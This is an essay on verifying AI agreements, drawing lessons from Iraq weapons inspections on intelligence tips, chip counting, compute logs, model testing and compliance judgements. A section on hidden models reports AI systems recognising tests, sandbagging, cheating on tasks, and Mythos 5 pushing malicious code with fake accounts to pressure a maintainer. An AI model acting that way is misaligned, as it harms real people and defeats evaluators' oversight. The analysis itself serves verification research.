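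Images are probably the easiest kind of intelligence to share, because handing one over does not put an agent in danger. The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft painted in UN colours, and governments also supplied and interpreted satellite images. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* says this gave inspectors good pictures at no cost, but made people doubt the information because UNSCOM depended so heavily on others for it. By 2002 UNMOVIC could buy commercial satellite images that showed details as small as about 60 cm across, so it could look at a building without asking a government. It still used American and French aircraft as well.

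Reports from human sources are harder to share. If only a few people know about a hidden workshop, an inspector who goes straight to it may expose the source. An agency can reduce this danger by naming the site without saying why it suspects it, or by waiting until several people could have been the source. The inspectors then get a vaguer or later tip, and cannot easily judge how reliable it is. Business records are often safer to share because many people in a company may have seen the same invoice. Inspectors can also show the invoice to the accused state and ask for an explanation.

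Secrecy also makes it difficult to withdraw a bad tip. *Case Study* describes a source, separate from Curveball, whom American intelligence had officially discredited almost a year before Powell's speech to the Security Council. His information still got into both the October 2002 estimate and the speech because the Pentagon's intelligence agency had never properly recalled his report. If an agency cannot warn its own government that a source has lied, inspectors who do not know which source a tip came from have little chance of finding out.

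In the months before the 2003 war, the IAEA repeatedly asked governments for "actionable information of direct and current value". In its final account, it said that they provided more towards the end, but that "the nature and extent of that information remained limited". The Niger documents show that governments sometimes held back material that inspectors needed. But the agencies also had very few sources in Iraq, so they may have had little to give. If so, the shortage of good tips was evidence against the October 2002 estimate, as was the failure of so many other tips.

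Tips also became less useful as the inspectors learned more. New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq* reports that tips were especially valuable in the early 1990s, when UNSCOM and the IAEA were working out where to go. Blix thought national intelligence was the inspectors' least useful source after 1998. He believed most of it came from defectors who knew little about Iraq's current work and had reason to tell agencies what they wanted to hear.

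### Being steered by a tip

A false tip wastes a day and can also skew which sites get inspected. Inspectors have a limited number of teams, so a government that supplies most of their leads can decide much of what they look at. It could keep them busy in one region, or send them to a military base because its own generals want to know what is there. Even an honest government can steer inspectors badly if it gives them only the leads that support its existing view.

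Time pressure makes this worse. UNMOVIC says it felt "tremendous pressure" in 2002–2003 to follow every lead, including governments' reports of underground facilities and mobile laboratories, while it was also trying to settle the old questions about Iraq's weapons. It might have made more progress on those questions if it could have ignored the weaker tips, but governments would then have accused it of not looking.

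Inspectors can partly protect themselves against bad tips by making the final choice of sites and keeping some teams for their own leads. They can also record how each government's tips turn out, even if they never learn who the sources were. After a dozen failed tips from one government, they would have good grounds to give its next tip lower priority. Even a visit that finds nothing intrudes on the inspected state's privacy, so a record of failures also helps inspectors show that they are not searching on one government's behalf.

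### UNSCOM and American spying

Iraq had accused inspectors of spying since 1991. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that the accusation was partly true. According to these reports, American intelligence had used UNSCOM's presence in Iraq to intercept Iraqi military and security communications, and had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's camera-monitoring system without telling UNSCOM. American officials replied that intelligence support was meant to help the inspectors, not to undermine Saddam's government.

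UNSCOM itself had wanted help with eavesdropping, to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons and documents. The security services that had collected the weapons papers in 1991 also protected Saddam, so an intercepted conversation between their officers might reveal where a truckload of files was going or where he was sleeping. Inspectors would need only the information about the files, but the government that ran the equipment would get both.

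UNSCOM was badly placed to keep its inspections separate from national intelligence work. Governments chose and paid almost all its staff and supplied most of its equipment. Its encryption came from a member state, and UNMOVIC acknowledges in its history that countries with advanced code-breaking could probably have read UNSCOM's messages. UNSCOM accepted this risk because it was mainly worried about Iraq listening in.

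The allegations made it much harder for UNSCOM to return to Iraq, but New Lines overstates their effect in saying that they forced it to stop work. UNSCOM's inspectors had left in December 1998, before the main reports appeared, and Iraq was already refusing to cooperate. UNMOVIC's history describes a "strong perception" that UNSCOM was compromised and under American influence, but does not settle how far this was true. By the end of 1999 the Security Council had replaced UNSCOM.

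The affair also gave Iraq a respectable reason for having kept inspectors out of its palaces and security offices. After 1999, even honest inspectors had to persuade host governments that they were not helping to choose targets for attack. The IAEA now has to do the same in Iran.

UNMOVIC tried to avoid the same problem by employing its own staff, buying more of its own equipment and recruiting from over 50 countries, all funded by a share of Iraq's oil revenue. But this independence made expertise harder to get. In UNSCOM's early years, governments had lent some of their best specialists for free. Few people know how to produce a biological weapon, and many of those who do have worked in a national weapons program, so an inspectorate that refused to hire anyone with that background to protect its independence would be much less competent.

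### Dividing the work

These cases support giving intelligence agencies most of the search for unknown sites. Agencies can watch a whole country and recruit people inside it without its permission. Companies, exiles and ordinary citizens can also provide leads. Inspectors should decide whether a lead is worth a visit, carry out the visit and report the result to all the parties. The agency that supplied the tip should not judge whether it was right.

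Inspectors still need ways to form their own suspicions. UNSCOM found the biological program by comparing purchases with declared needs, and the IAEA detected North Korea's false declaration by analysing samples. Both methods depend on a state declaring something that inspectors can check. They are much less likely to reveal a separate program that uses none of the declared sites, staff or suppliers.

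Information should flow mostly from intelligence agencies to inspectors. If inspectors privately give one government more than they give the others, the inspected state has good reason to treat them as that government's spies. This restriction is a sacrifice for intelligence agencies, which would like to know exactly what the inspectors saw so they can improve their next tip. Inspectors can tell an agency whether its lead was useful, but they should put any detailed findings in a report that the other parties can read too.

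An agency may also withhold a tip. Israel did not tell the IAEA about the Syrian reactor before bombing it in September 2007, and the United States did not do so until the following April. Israel may have feared that Syria would stall the inspectors until the reactor was running. By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building, and the IAEA took another three years to conclude that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

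## Whether these advantages carry over to AI agreements

No treaty yet limits how many AI chips a country may own or how capable an AI system may become. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), but the channel gives inspectors nothing to check. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could help the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks. Researchers have proposed many verification methods, but rival states have not tried them on each other.

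### What an agreement could restrict

A developer trains a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Researchers measure this work, or "compute", by counting arithmetic operations. The finished weights are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy, and running the model takes far fewer chips than training it.

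An agreement could restrict several parts of this process, and inspectors would examine different things for each.

| Restriction | What inspectors could examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks of AI chips | The chips, factory output, sales records | Chips that nobody has declared |
| Large training runs | Computing logs, power use, network traffic | A developer can spread one run over several sites |
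| Dangerous capabilities | The model, by testing it | Knowing that it is the right model and that the tests are good enough |
| Automated AI research | Code, experiment records, requests to AI models, staff | Many experiments need very few chips |

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any human specialists, so there would be fewer people to notice or question.

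Proposals differ widely on how much training to allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which cap the compute for one training run, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest cap is in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would also have inspectors monitor groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.

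A ceiling on compute is only a rough substitute for a limit on what a model can do, which is what governments care about. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They consider dual use a harder problem in AI than in arms control. Judging how chips are used is certainly harder than finding sarin, but much of the trouble in Iraq also involved dual-use items, such as aluminium tubes and growth medium.

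### Counting the chips

The simplest proposal is to count chips by hand. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which each country declares its AI chips and international inspectors visit the data centres to count them. The inspectors also install cameras so that nobody can remove the chips unseen.

New chips would enter the register at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten want someone to follow each chip through testing and packaging until a monitored data centre installs it. This is feasible because few companies can make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Arms inspectors have monitored what leaves a factory before. According to Andersson Sundén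 and colleagues, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and checked every truck that left.

Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show the maximum distance between the chip and each server. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its signal must come from within 1,500 km, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key stored inside it. If the owner extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. Those who wrote the draft treaty doubt that current chips could withstand a state that tried to extract the key.

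Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares IAEA methods with possible AI equivalents and rates hardware inventories as having low feasibility. The two views are compatible because counting chips is technically easy but no organisation has the authority to demand the inventories.

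### Checking what a data centre computed

Inspectors who have counted the chips still don't know what the chips are doing. Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones. The main proposal for checking is a kind of bookkeeping, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator logs every job its chips run. It also gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the records, which would expose any later change.
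2. Inspectors use power meters and network monitors to check whether the chips were busy at times when the log shows them idle.
3. They pick some jobs from the log and run them again on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results match.
4. They add up the chip time they cannot account for and check that it is too little for a prohibited training run.

The last step becomes harder as the ceiling falls. If an H100 carries out about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90 per cent of that time to rule out such a run. With a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations, a violation would take up nearly the whole month, so inspectors would need to account for much less of the time.

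Repeating a sample of jobs can be quite effective at catching false records. If an operator falsified the records of 10 per cent of its jobs, all equal in size, and inspectors repeated 50 jobs chosen at random, they would have a 99.5 per cent chance of picking at least one with a false record. But they would also have to recognise the record as false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting code and data designed to pass this kind of check as an unsolved problem.

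Power meters are useful for estimating how much computing took place, but much less useful for identifying what kind. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish training from other work if a state was trying to disguise it. They are more optimistic about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas sending text answers to users takes very little. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links out. The groups could still serve users, but could not efficiently train a large model together.

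### Testing the models

Under a third set of proposals, inspectors would test the model directly. They would first need to confirm that the developer has given them the same model that customers use. The developer could run the model in a secure part of a chip that produces a fingerprint of its weights, and inspectors could compare this with the fingerprint of the customers' model. They would then give the model tasks that measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.

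A limited form of joint inspection already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the AI company Anthropic. The parties inspected the testing code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, so that each could learn the result without seeing the others' data. Harack thinks evaluators could use this approach on commercial models at scale today, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

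Tests could also reveal a breach of other rules. If an agreement required AI progress to stop and a company's new model turned out much better than its last one, inspectors would want to know why. Scher cautions that such a result could justify only further investigation, because nobody can predict very well how much a given change in training will improve a model.

### How soon the methods could work

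Most of these proposals describe their technical methods as not yet ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods needed years of research and development. They thought access could often make up for this, since inspectors who are next to the chips can rely less on the chips' built-in security.

Baker and colleagues describe six separate ways to verify an agreement. Three are technical, using security features in the chips, devices that monitor the network, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think states could use these last three with relatively little preparation, but that cheats could probably get round the technical methods until there is substantial progress in developing them.

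Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They think detailed rules on AI in weapons are much less likely to become verifiable. Their estimate is more believable than one based on current conditions because it assumes that developers will be able to train models across many small sites and that algorithms may improve quickly.

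These are still forecasts by people who mostly want such agreements to succeed. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. He therefore has a reason to hope verification is possible, although he openly describes in his papers where it fails.

### What a visit to a data centre can settle

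Inspectors can enter a data centre as easily as a factory, if its owner lets them. They can count the chips, see whether any are missing, and check whether the power supply matches the declaration. Physical access should therefore work well for checking limits on chip stocks.

On-site inspection works less well for AI training. A uranium plant leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but a chip used in a prohibited training run last month looks like any other. Unless someone installed meters or saved logs beforehand, inspectors might have nothing to measure. They could still search for documents, and Scher expects researchers to leave some because it is hard to do research without recording ideas and experiments.

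Software is also easier to move than equipment. Iraq needed a convoy of trucks to remove its enrichment magnets, and inspectors photographed the convoy. A developer can copy a model over a network and run it in another country, and deleting the copy that inspectors found would not affect the others. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want to rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, with visits when something looks wrong. That is sensible for declared data centres, but monitoring equipment can't cover a site that nobody knows about.

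### Finding people who can judge the evidence

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000–3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years of service, so it loses experienced people.

Not every inspector needs to be a leading engineer. Counting chips and maintaining cameras takes care and some training, but no knowledge of how to build a model. The pay gap matters most when inspectors must read unfamiliar training code and decide whether it uses a banned method. The OPCW has about a hundred inspectors, and paying that many specialists $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. Rich states could afford that if they took the agreement seriously, though an international body might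 find it awkward to pay some inspectors ten times as much as others.

Independent inspectors would also be harder to recruit. In 2002 the IAEA could draw on people from government weapons laboratories who knew how to enrich uranium. Most of the equivalent experts in AI work for the companies they would be inspecting. Some recruits would still own shares in their old employer or hope to go back. Their knowledge would also go out of date quickly, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months.

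Scher suggests having an AI system read a developer's code and report only possible violations to inspectors. This would save labour and protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to be sure that nobody could trick the system and that it was not sabotaging the review.

### Chip registers and ageing tests

A chip register could be as useful to AI inspectors as the list of tagged machine tools was in Iraq, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count again the next year. The register would need a good initial count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

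Records of what models can do go out of date much faster. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR by then had too few tasks that were hard enough.

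The problem remained in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure. If the time horizon doubled every four months, for example, it would grow eightfold in a year, and testers would need tasks eight times as long to keep up. Finding out how long such tasks take people is expensive, because someone has to spend weeks doing them.

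An agreement that slowed AI progress would also keep tests useful for longer. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report suggests that evaluators might then catch up. The problem would be worst at the start, when inspectors would need a reliable record of existing models but have only tests that were already becoming less useful.

### Whether evaluators depend on developers

Evaluators can currently see a company's most advanced models only if the company lets them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Outsiders usually get much less access than this, but an evaluator that embarrassed one of these companies might not be given access again.

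A company also controls much of the information that evaluators need to interpret their results. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete a checklist. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An arms inspector would check such answers against documents and equipment where possible.

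METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers about the cuts. Outsiders therefore know METR's main conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning behind them, whereas the IAEA gave the Security Council detailed reasons for its findings on Iraq.

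METR has criticised Anthropic despite depending on it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's risk report and found that its conclusion was not adequately supported, partly because it relied too much on a staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR access for the October assessment. This is encouraging, but one company's tolerance of criticism is weak evidence of how a government would react if an evaluator accused it of breaking a treaty.

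Money can create a similar problem, because an evaluator paid by a developer has a reason to keep its client happy. AISI is part of a British government department, so developers do not fund it, but it might hesitate to offend a company that its government wanted to attract. Evaluators can also have reasons to exaggerate. Someone who believes that a violation could cause human extinction may read ambiguous evidence as proof of a violation, much as intelligence analysts did with the gaps in Iraq's accounts.

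### Secret data centres

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. Their evidence near that threshold is thin because it comes from one open study of a program that classifies satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. An intelligence agency might do better than this program.

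Cooling equipment is the main sign that reveals a site, and it is more ordinary at smaller sites. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of the sites, along with the time each would need to perform 10²⁴ operations at the H100 speed assumed earlier. That number of operations is the lowest ceiling in the proposals.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer would see | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
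|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

A site too small for satellites to single out could therefore break the strictest limit in a month. Even the largest site in the table would need about eight years to break a limit of 10²⁷. High limits are much easier to enforce, but they also permit more capable models.

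Better algorithms make the problem worse. If developers learn to get the same abilities from a tenth of the compute, a violator can use a tenth of the chips or finish in a tenth of the time. Several small sites may also be able to work together as methods for training over slow connections improve. Research experiments need even less compute. Scher cites a study which found that developers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

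Deliberate hiding makes sites of every size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They expect investigators to be able to trace many of the chips whose owners are still unknown, but about a million could remain unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 each.

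Some people have suggested that states could hide data centres under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or underwater images would reveal them. When work on the paper began, it was unclear whether anyone could build such sites on the scale needed to train leading models, and nobody had seriously investigated how to detect them.

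Tracking chips seems more promising than searching for buildings. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for those that existed before the agreement. Each year without tracking adds to the number of chips they might have to look for.

People may also reveal a secret site. The draft treaty notes that a data centre needs researchers, operators, equipment suppliers and cooling technicians. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find secret projects, which is also how outsiders found most hidden nuclear sites. But a container with 100 chips needs very few staff, and it will need even fewer if AI does the research.

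### Hidden models and models that recognise tests

A developer could also deceive inspectors by showing them a weaker model than its best one. Comparing fingerprints would prevent the developer from testing one model and selling another, but it would not reveal a stronger model that the developer never declared and used only inside the company. Inspectors would have to find that model through computing logs, staff or documents.

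The developer could instead prepare a model specifically to pass the inspection. Harack warns that a developer who knew the tests in advance could "teach to the test", so that a model passed while still having the abilities the agreement was meant to prevent. Inspectors therefore need to keep some tests secret, as UNMOVIC kept its destinations secret from Iraqi minders.

Inspecting an AI model is harder in one respect than inspecting a centrifuge, because the model may respond differently if it detects signs of a test. It could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. METR checked GPT-5 for this by having another AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also uncovered many cases of cheating on the tasks.

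An accident at AISI in July 2026 showed how hard such reasoning can be to interpret. According to AISI (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a cybersecurity test by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in a simulation for AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other companies.

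In this case, Mythos 5 mistook a real target for a simulated one, rather than behaving well to fool inspectors. But the case shows that a model can be unreliable when it says it is in a test, so inspectors cannot simply discard every result in which it says so. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is being tested.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models did better in the same scenario. Training might have improved them, or they might have been better at recognising a test. An inspector who could not tell which explanation was right would learn much less from a clean result than from a bad one.

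### What inspection could give away

Inspectors at a missile factory might learn how a weapon works, but they would still need a factory to build it, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself. Training methods are valuable too, and a short description can be enough to reveal one. Anthropic said it removed evidence from METR's report to avoid helping other AI developers. A government that used AI for military planning or intelligence would have even more to hide.

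Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They propose that rival states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The inspected state would bring its models and records there, and a program that both sides had examined would check them and release only the result. This arrangement would also protect the inspectors' secrets, since a good test for biological weapons knowledge may contain dangerous information.

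Such a program has one clear advantage over a human inspector, which is that its memory can be erased. But it can answer only the questions its designers thought to ask. The inspectors at Djerf al Nadaf went to collect samples, but their best evidence against Curveball was that the building had no doors where he had said they were. A program that reported only whether the samples were clean would have missed that.

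## Who should judge compliance with an AI agreement

Suppose inspectors find that a data centre's chips drew full power for nine days when the operator's log shows them idle. The people who decide whether this was a prohibited training run, a faulty meter or sloppy record-keeping need not be the ones who decide whether to accuse a government of breaking the agreement.

### Collecting, assessing and judging

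"Judging compliance" can mean any of three jobs. Collecting evidence means reading the meters, counting the chips and questioning the staff. Assessing it means working out what probably happened and how sure to be. Making the compliance judgement means formally finding that a party has kept or broken the agreement.

Collecting evidence depends mostly on access, while assessing it takes technical skill and a willingness to accept an unwelcome answer. A compliance judgement also needs authority, because a finding that the other parties ignore achieves little. The judgement can depend on questions that evidence alone does not settle, such as whether a small breach is serious enough to count.

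In early 2003, inspectors collected and assessed evidence in Iraq. The Security Council was supposed to consider their reports, but its members could not agree on what to do. The American and British governments then judged Iraq's compliance themselves, relying heavily on their intelligence agencies' assessments. More accurate inspections could not have prevented this, because the inspectors had no say in that decision.

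### How existing treaties assign the work

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines several security agreements for lessons about AI. The table covers four of its cases and adds the nuclear test ban.

| Agreement | Who collects evidence | Who assesses it | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA inspectors | IAEA staff | The IAEA's board of 35 states, which can refer a case to the Security Council |
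| Chemical weapons ban | OPCW inspectors | OPCW staff | Member states, through a council of 41 and a conference of all members |
| Nuclear test ban | An international monitoring network | Each state, using the network's data | Each state |
| US–Russian nuclear arms treaties | Each side's inspectors and satellites | Each side's own agencies | Each side; a joint commission tries to settle disputes |
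| Biological weapons ban | National intelligence agencies, since the treaty provides no inspectors | Each state | Each state |

None of these agreements lets inspectors make the final judgement. Even the IAEA, which has the most experience of inspection, leaves it to the governments on its board. Thirteen of the board's seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's member states elect the other 22 for two-year terms.

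Judging compliance can be slow. Inspectors saw the centrifuges at Natanz in February 2003, but the IAEA's board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 2006. Much of that delay came from governments trying to negotiate with Iran, so faster inspections would not have removed it.

The test ban organisation sends its data to member states and lets them decide whether a tremor was a bomb. A small country can therefore check a powerful one's accusation without having satellites or spies. This works well for seismic data because many universities can read it and it reveals few secrets. The logs of an AI data centre contain many secrets, so an AI body could probably share only summaries with most of its members.

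Under the US–Russian treaties, each side could accuse the other without anyone's permission. A joint commission discussed disputes in private and could settle them only if both sides agreed. This worked for the disputes under the first START treaty but did not save New START. Russia halted inspections in August 2022, the United States formally accused it of non-compliance in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation a month later. The treaty lapsed in 2026. The lack of a neutral body hardly mattered in this case because nobody doubted that the inspections had stopped, but it would have mattered much more if the accusation had been about hidden warheads.

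The biological weapons ban had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program for years until defectors exposed it.

Treaties also differ in how easily one state can force an inspection of another. Under the chemical weapons ban, this is called a challenge inspection, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours. Under the test ban, which has not yet entered into force, at least 30 of 51 council members would have to vote for an inspection. An accused state's allies can therefore block an inspection much more easily under the test ban.

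### What states have usually chosen

In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues studied who verifies compliance with arms control agreements made between 1959 and 2015, using an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms (treaty provisions for checking compliance). In bilateral agreements, the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In multilateral agreements, the parties do so under 53 per cent of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty carries out 26 per cent, and an existing outside body carries out the remaining 21 per cent.

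Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties for the same 99 mechanisms. Neither page explains the difference, but their percentages match.

Challenge inspections are much more common in mechanisms run by international bodies (9 of 21) than in those the parties run themselves (4 of 78). States seem to want a neutral investigator when they expect an accusation.

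These figures describe what treaties allow, not how often states used these provisions or how well they worked. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states tend not to make formal challenges when a great power backs the suspected violator. In the first 25 years of the chemical weapons ban, no member requested a challenge inspection. The 58 bilateral mechanisms are also weaker evidence than they look, because the same two countries negotiated many of them.

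National technical means appear mainly in bilateral treaties too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and similar intelligence collection, all in bilateral treaties. They may have missed at least one, because the test ban contains similar language.

A third Uppsala team, Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was. *Trust but Quantify* gave START 58.7, New START 56.8 and the biological weapons ban 18.8. The scores depend on weights that the team chose, but the gap is large. The team explains the high scores mainly by political symmetry, because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand close checks of each other. The 2015 Iran deal scored 48.8 with IAEA inspectors, so rivals can get intrusive verification without inspecting each other directly.

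The Uppsala teams give different but compatible advice. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee AI labs, while preparing an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an agreement among many states would need a new inspectorate from the start. If 50 countries inspected each other, they would have to manage 1,225 pairings.

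### The case for international evaluators

The main argument for international evaluators is that they could repeat what the inspectors did well in Iraq: visit sites, publish their reasons and answer to many governments rather than one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that other states would find the evaluators' conclusions harder to dismiss as political.

Who judges compliance matters most to countries other than the United States and China. Without an international body, a government in Brazil or Kenya would have to decide whether to support sanctions based on evidence it could not see, supplied by a rival of the accused country.

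Critics reply that no great power will let foreign officials decide whether its rival is building something that could threaten its survival. They are probably right about the judgement of compliance, and existing treaties reflect this. The objection is weaker when evaluators only assess the evidence, because governments could still disagree with the assessment and act on their own, though they would have to explain why.

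Another objection is that evaluators would depend on national agencies' tips to find secret data centres. Recruiting experts would also take time, so a new inspectorate might be least competent in the agreement's first years.

### The case for national intelligence agencies

A government that fears a rival's secret AI project will investigate it whatever the agreement says. Its agencies can already search for undeclared sites and report within days without waiting for a board of 35 states to negotiate a text.

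IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing in other countries without their cooperation. These methods would be useful even if nobody signed an agreement, and they would protect the United States if another party expelled the inspectors.

Supporters can also point to the Cold War, when treaties helped to cut the American and Soviet arsenals even though each side relied on its own satellites and inspectors. But a building full of chips is much harder to interpret from above than a missile silo, which is large, fixed and has one purpose. That makes AI more like Iraq's dual-use factories than Soviet missile fields.

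The accused state also has no way to answer a secret assessment. If American agencies said that China had broken the agreement and Chinese agencies denied it, other countries could only choose whom to trust. After Washington's mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, many would hesitate to believe it even when it was right.

Governments could reduce these problems by protecting dissent and letting their own specialists decide technical questions, but they cannot easily remove intelligence agencies' connection to policy. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the White House's new Super Intelligence Force. If the same official helped set AI policy and oversaw the agencies that assess foreign AI, analysts might again find it risky to contradict that policy.

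### A joint body beside two national efforts

The most detailed attempt to combine the two approaches is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would create a Coalition Technical Body to track chips, monitor data centres and coordinate inspections. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee this body and could veto its decisions.

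Each of the two powers would keep its own verification effort, built on its intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to give both powers everything it received or produced, unfiltered. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing, at the site, before it could start.

A dispute would go through these steps:

1. A party tells the accused state, the head of the technical body and the council what it suspects. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge this and five days to explain itself.
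2. If the explanation is not good enough, the accuser can ask the council for a challenge inspection. All council members have to agree.
3. The accused state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave.
4. The council decides whether there was a violation. It can then demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

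The arrangement has three advantages. Both powers would start from the same declarations and meter readings, so they would have fewer facts to argue about. Neither would have to trust the other's analysts or the technical body's. The deadlines are also short enough to keep up with a technology that changes within months.

Its main weakness is the need for consensus. The council has two members, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, and apparently also a finding that it had broken the agreement. That protects a violator far better than the chemical weapons ban does. The procedure would work mostly against countries that are not on the council.

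The draft offers a way around a veto. A party with "credible evidence" of a serious violation could take what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. These should normally be a last resort, but the council does not have to find a violation first. It would review the actions afterwards, and the country that had acted could presumably veto any criticism.

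In the hardest cases, the United States and China would each judge compliance alone, using their own intelligence. The United States and Britain did much the same over Iraq, and China would be a far more dangerous opponent than Iraq was.

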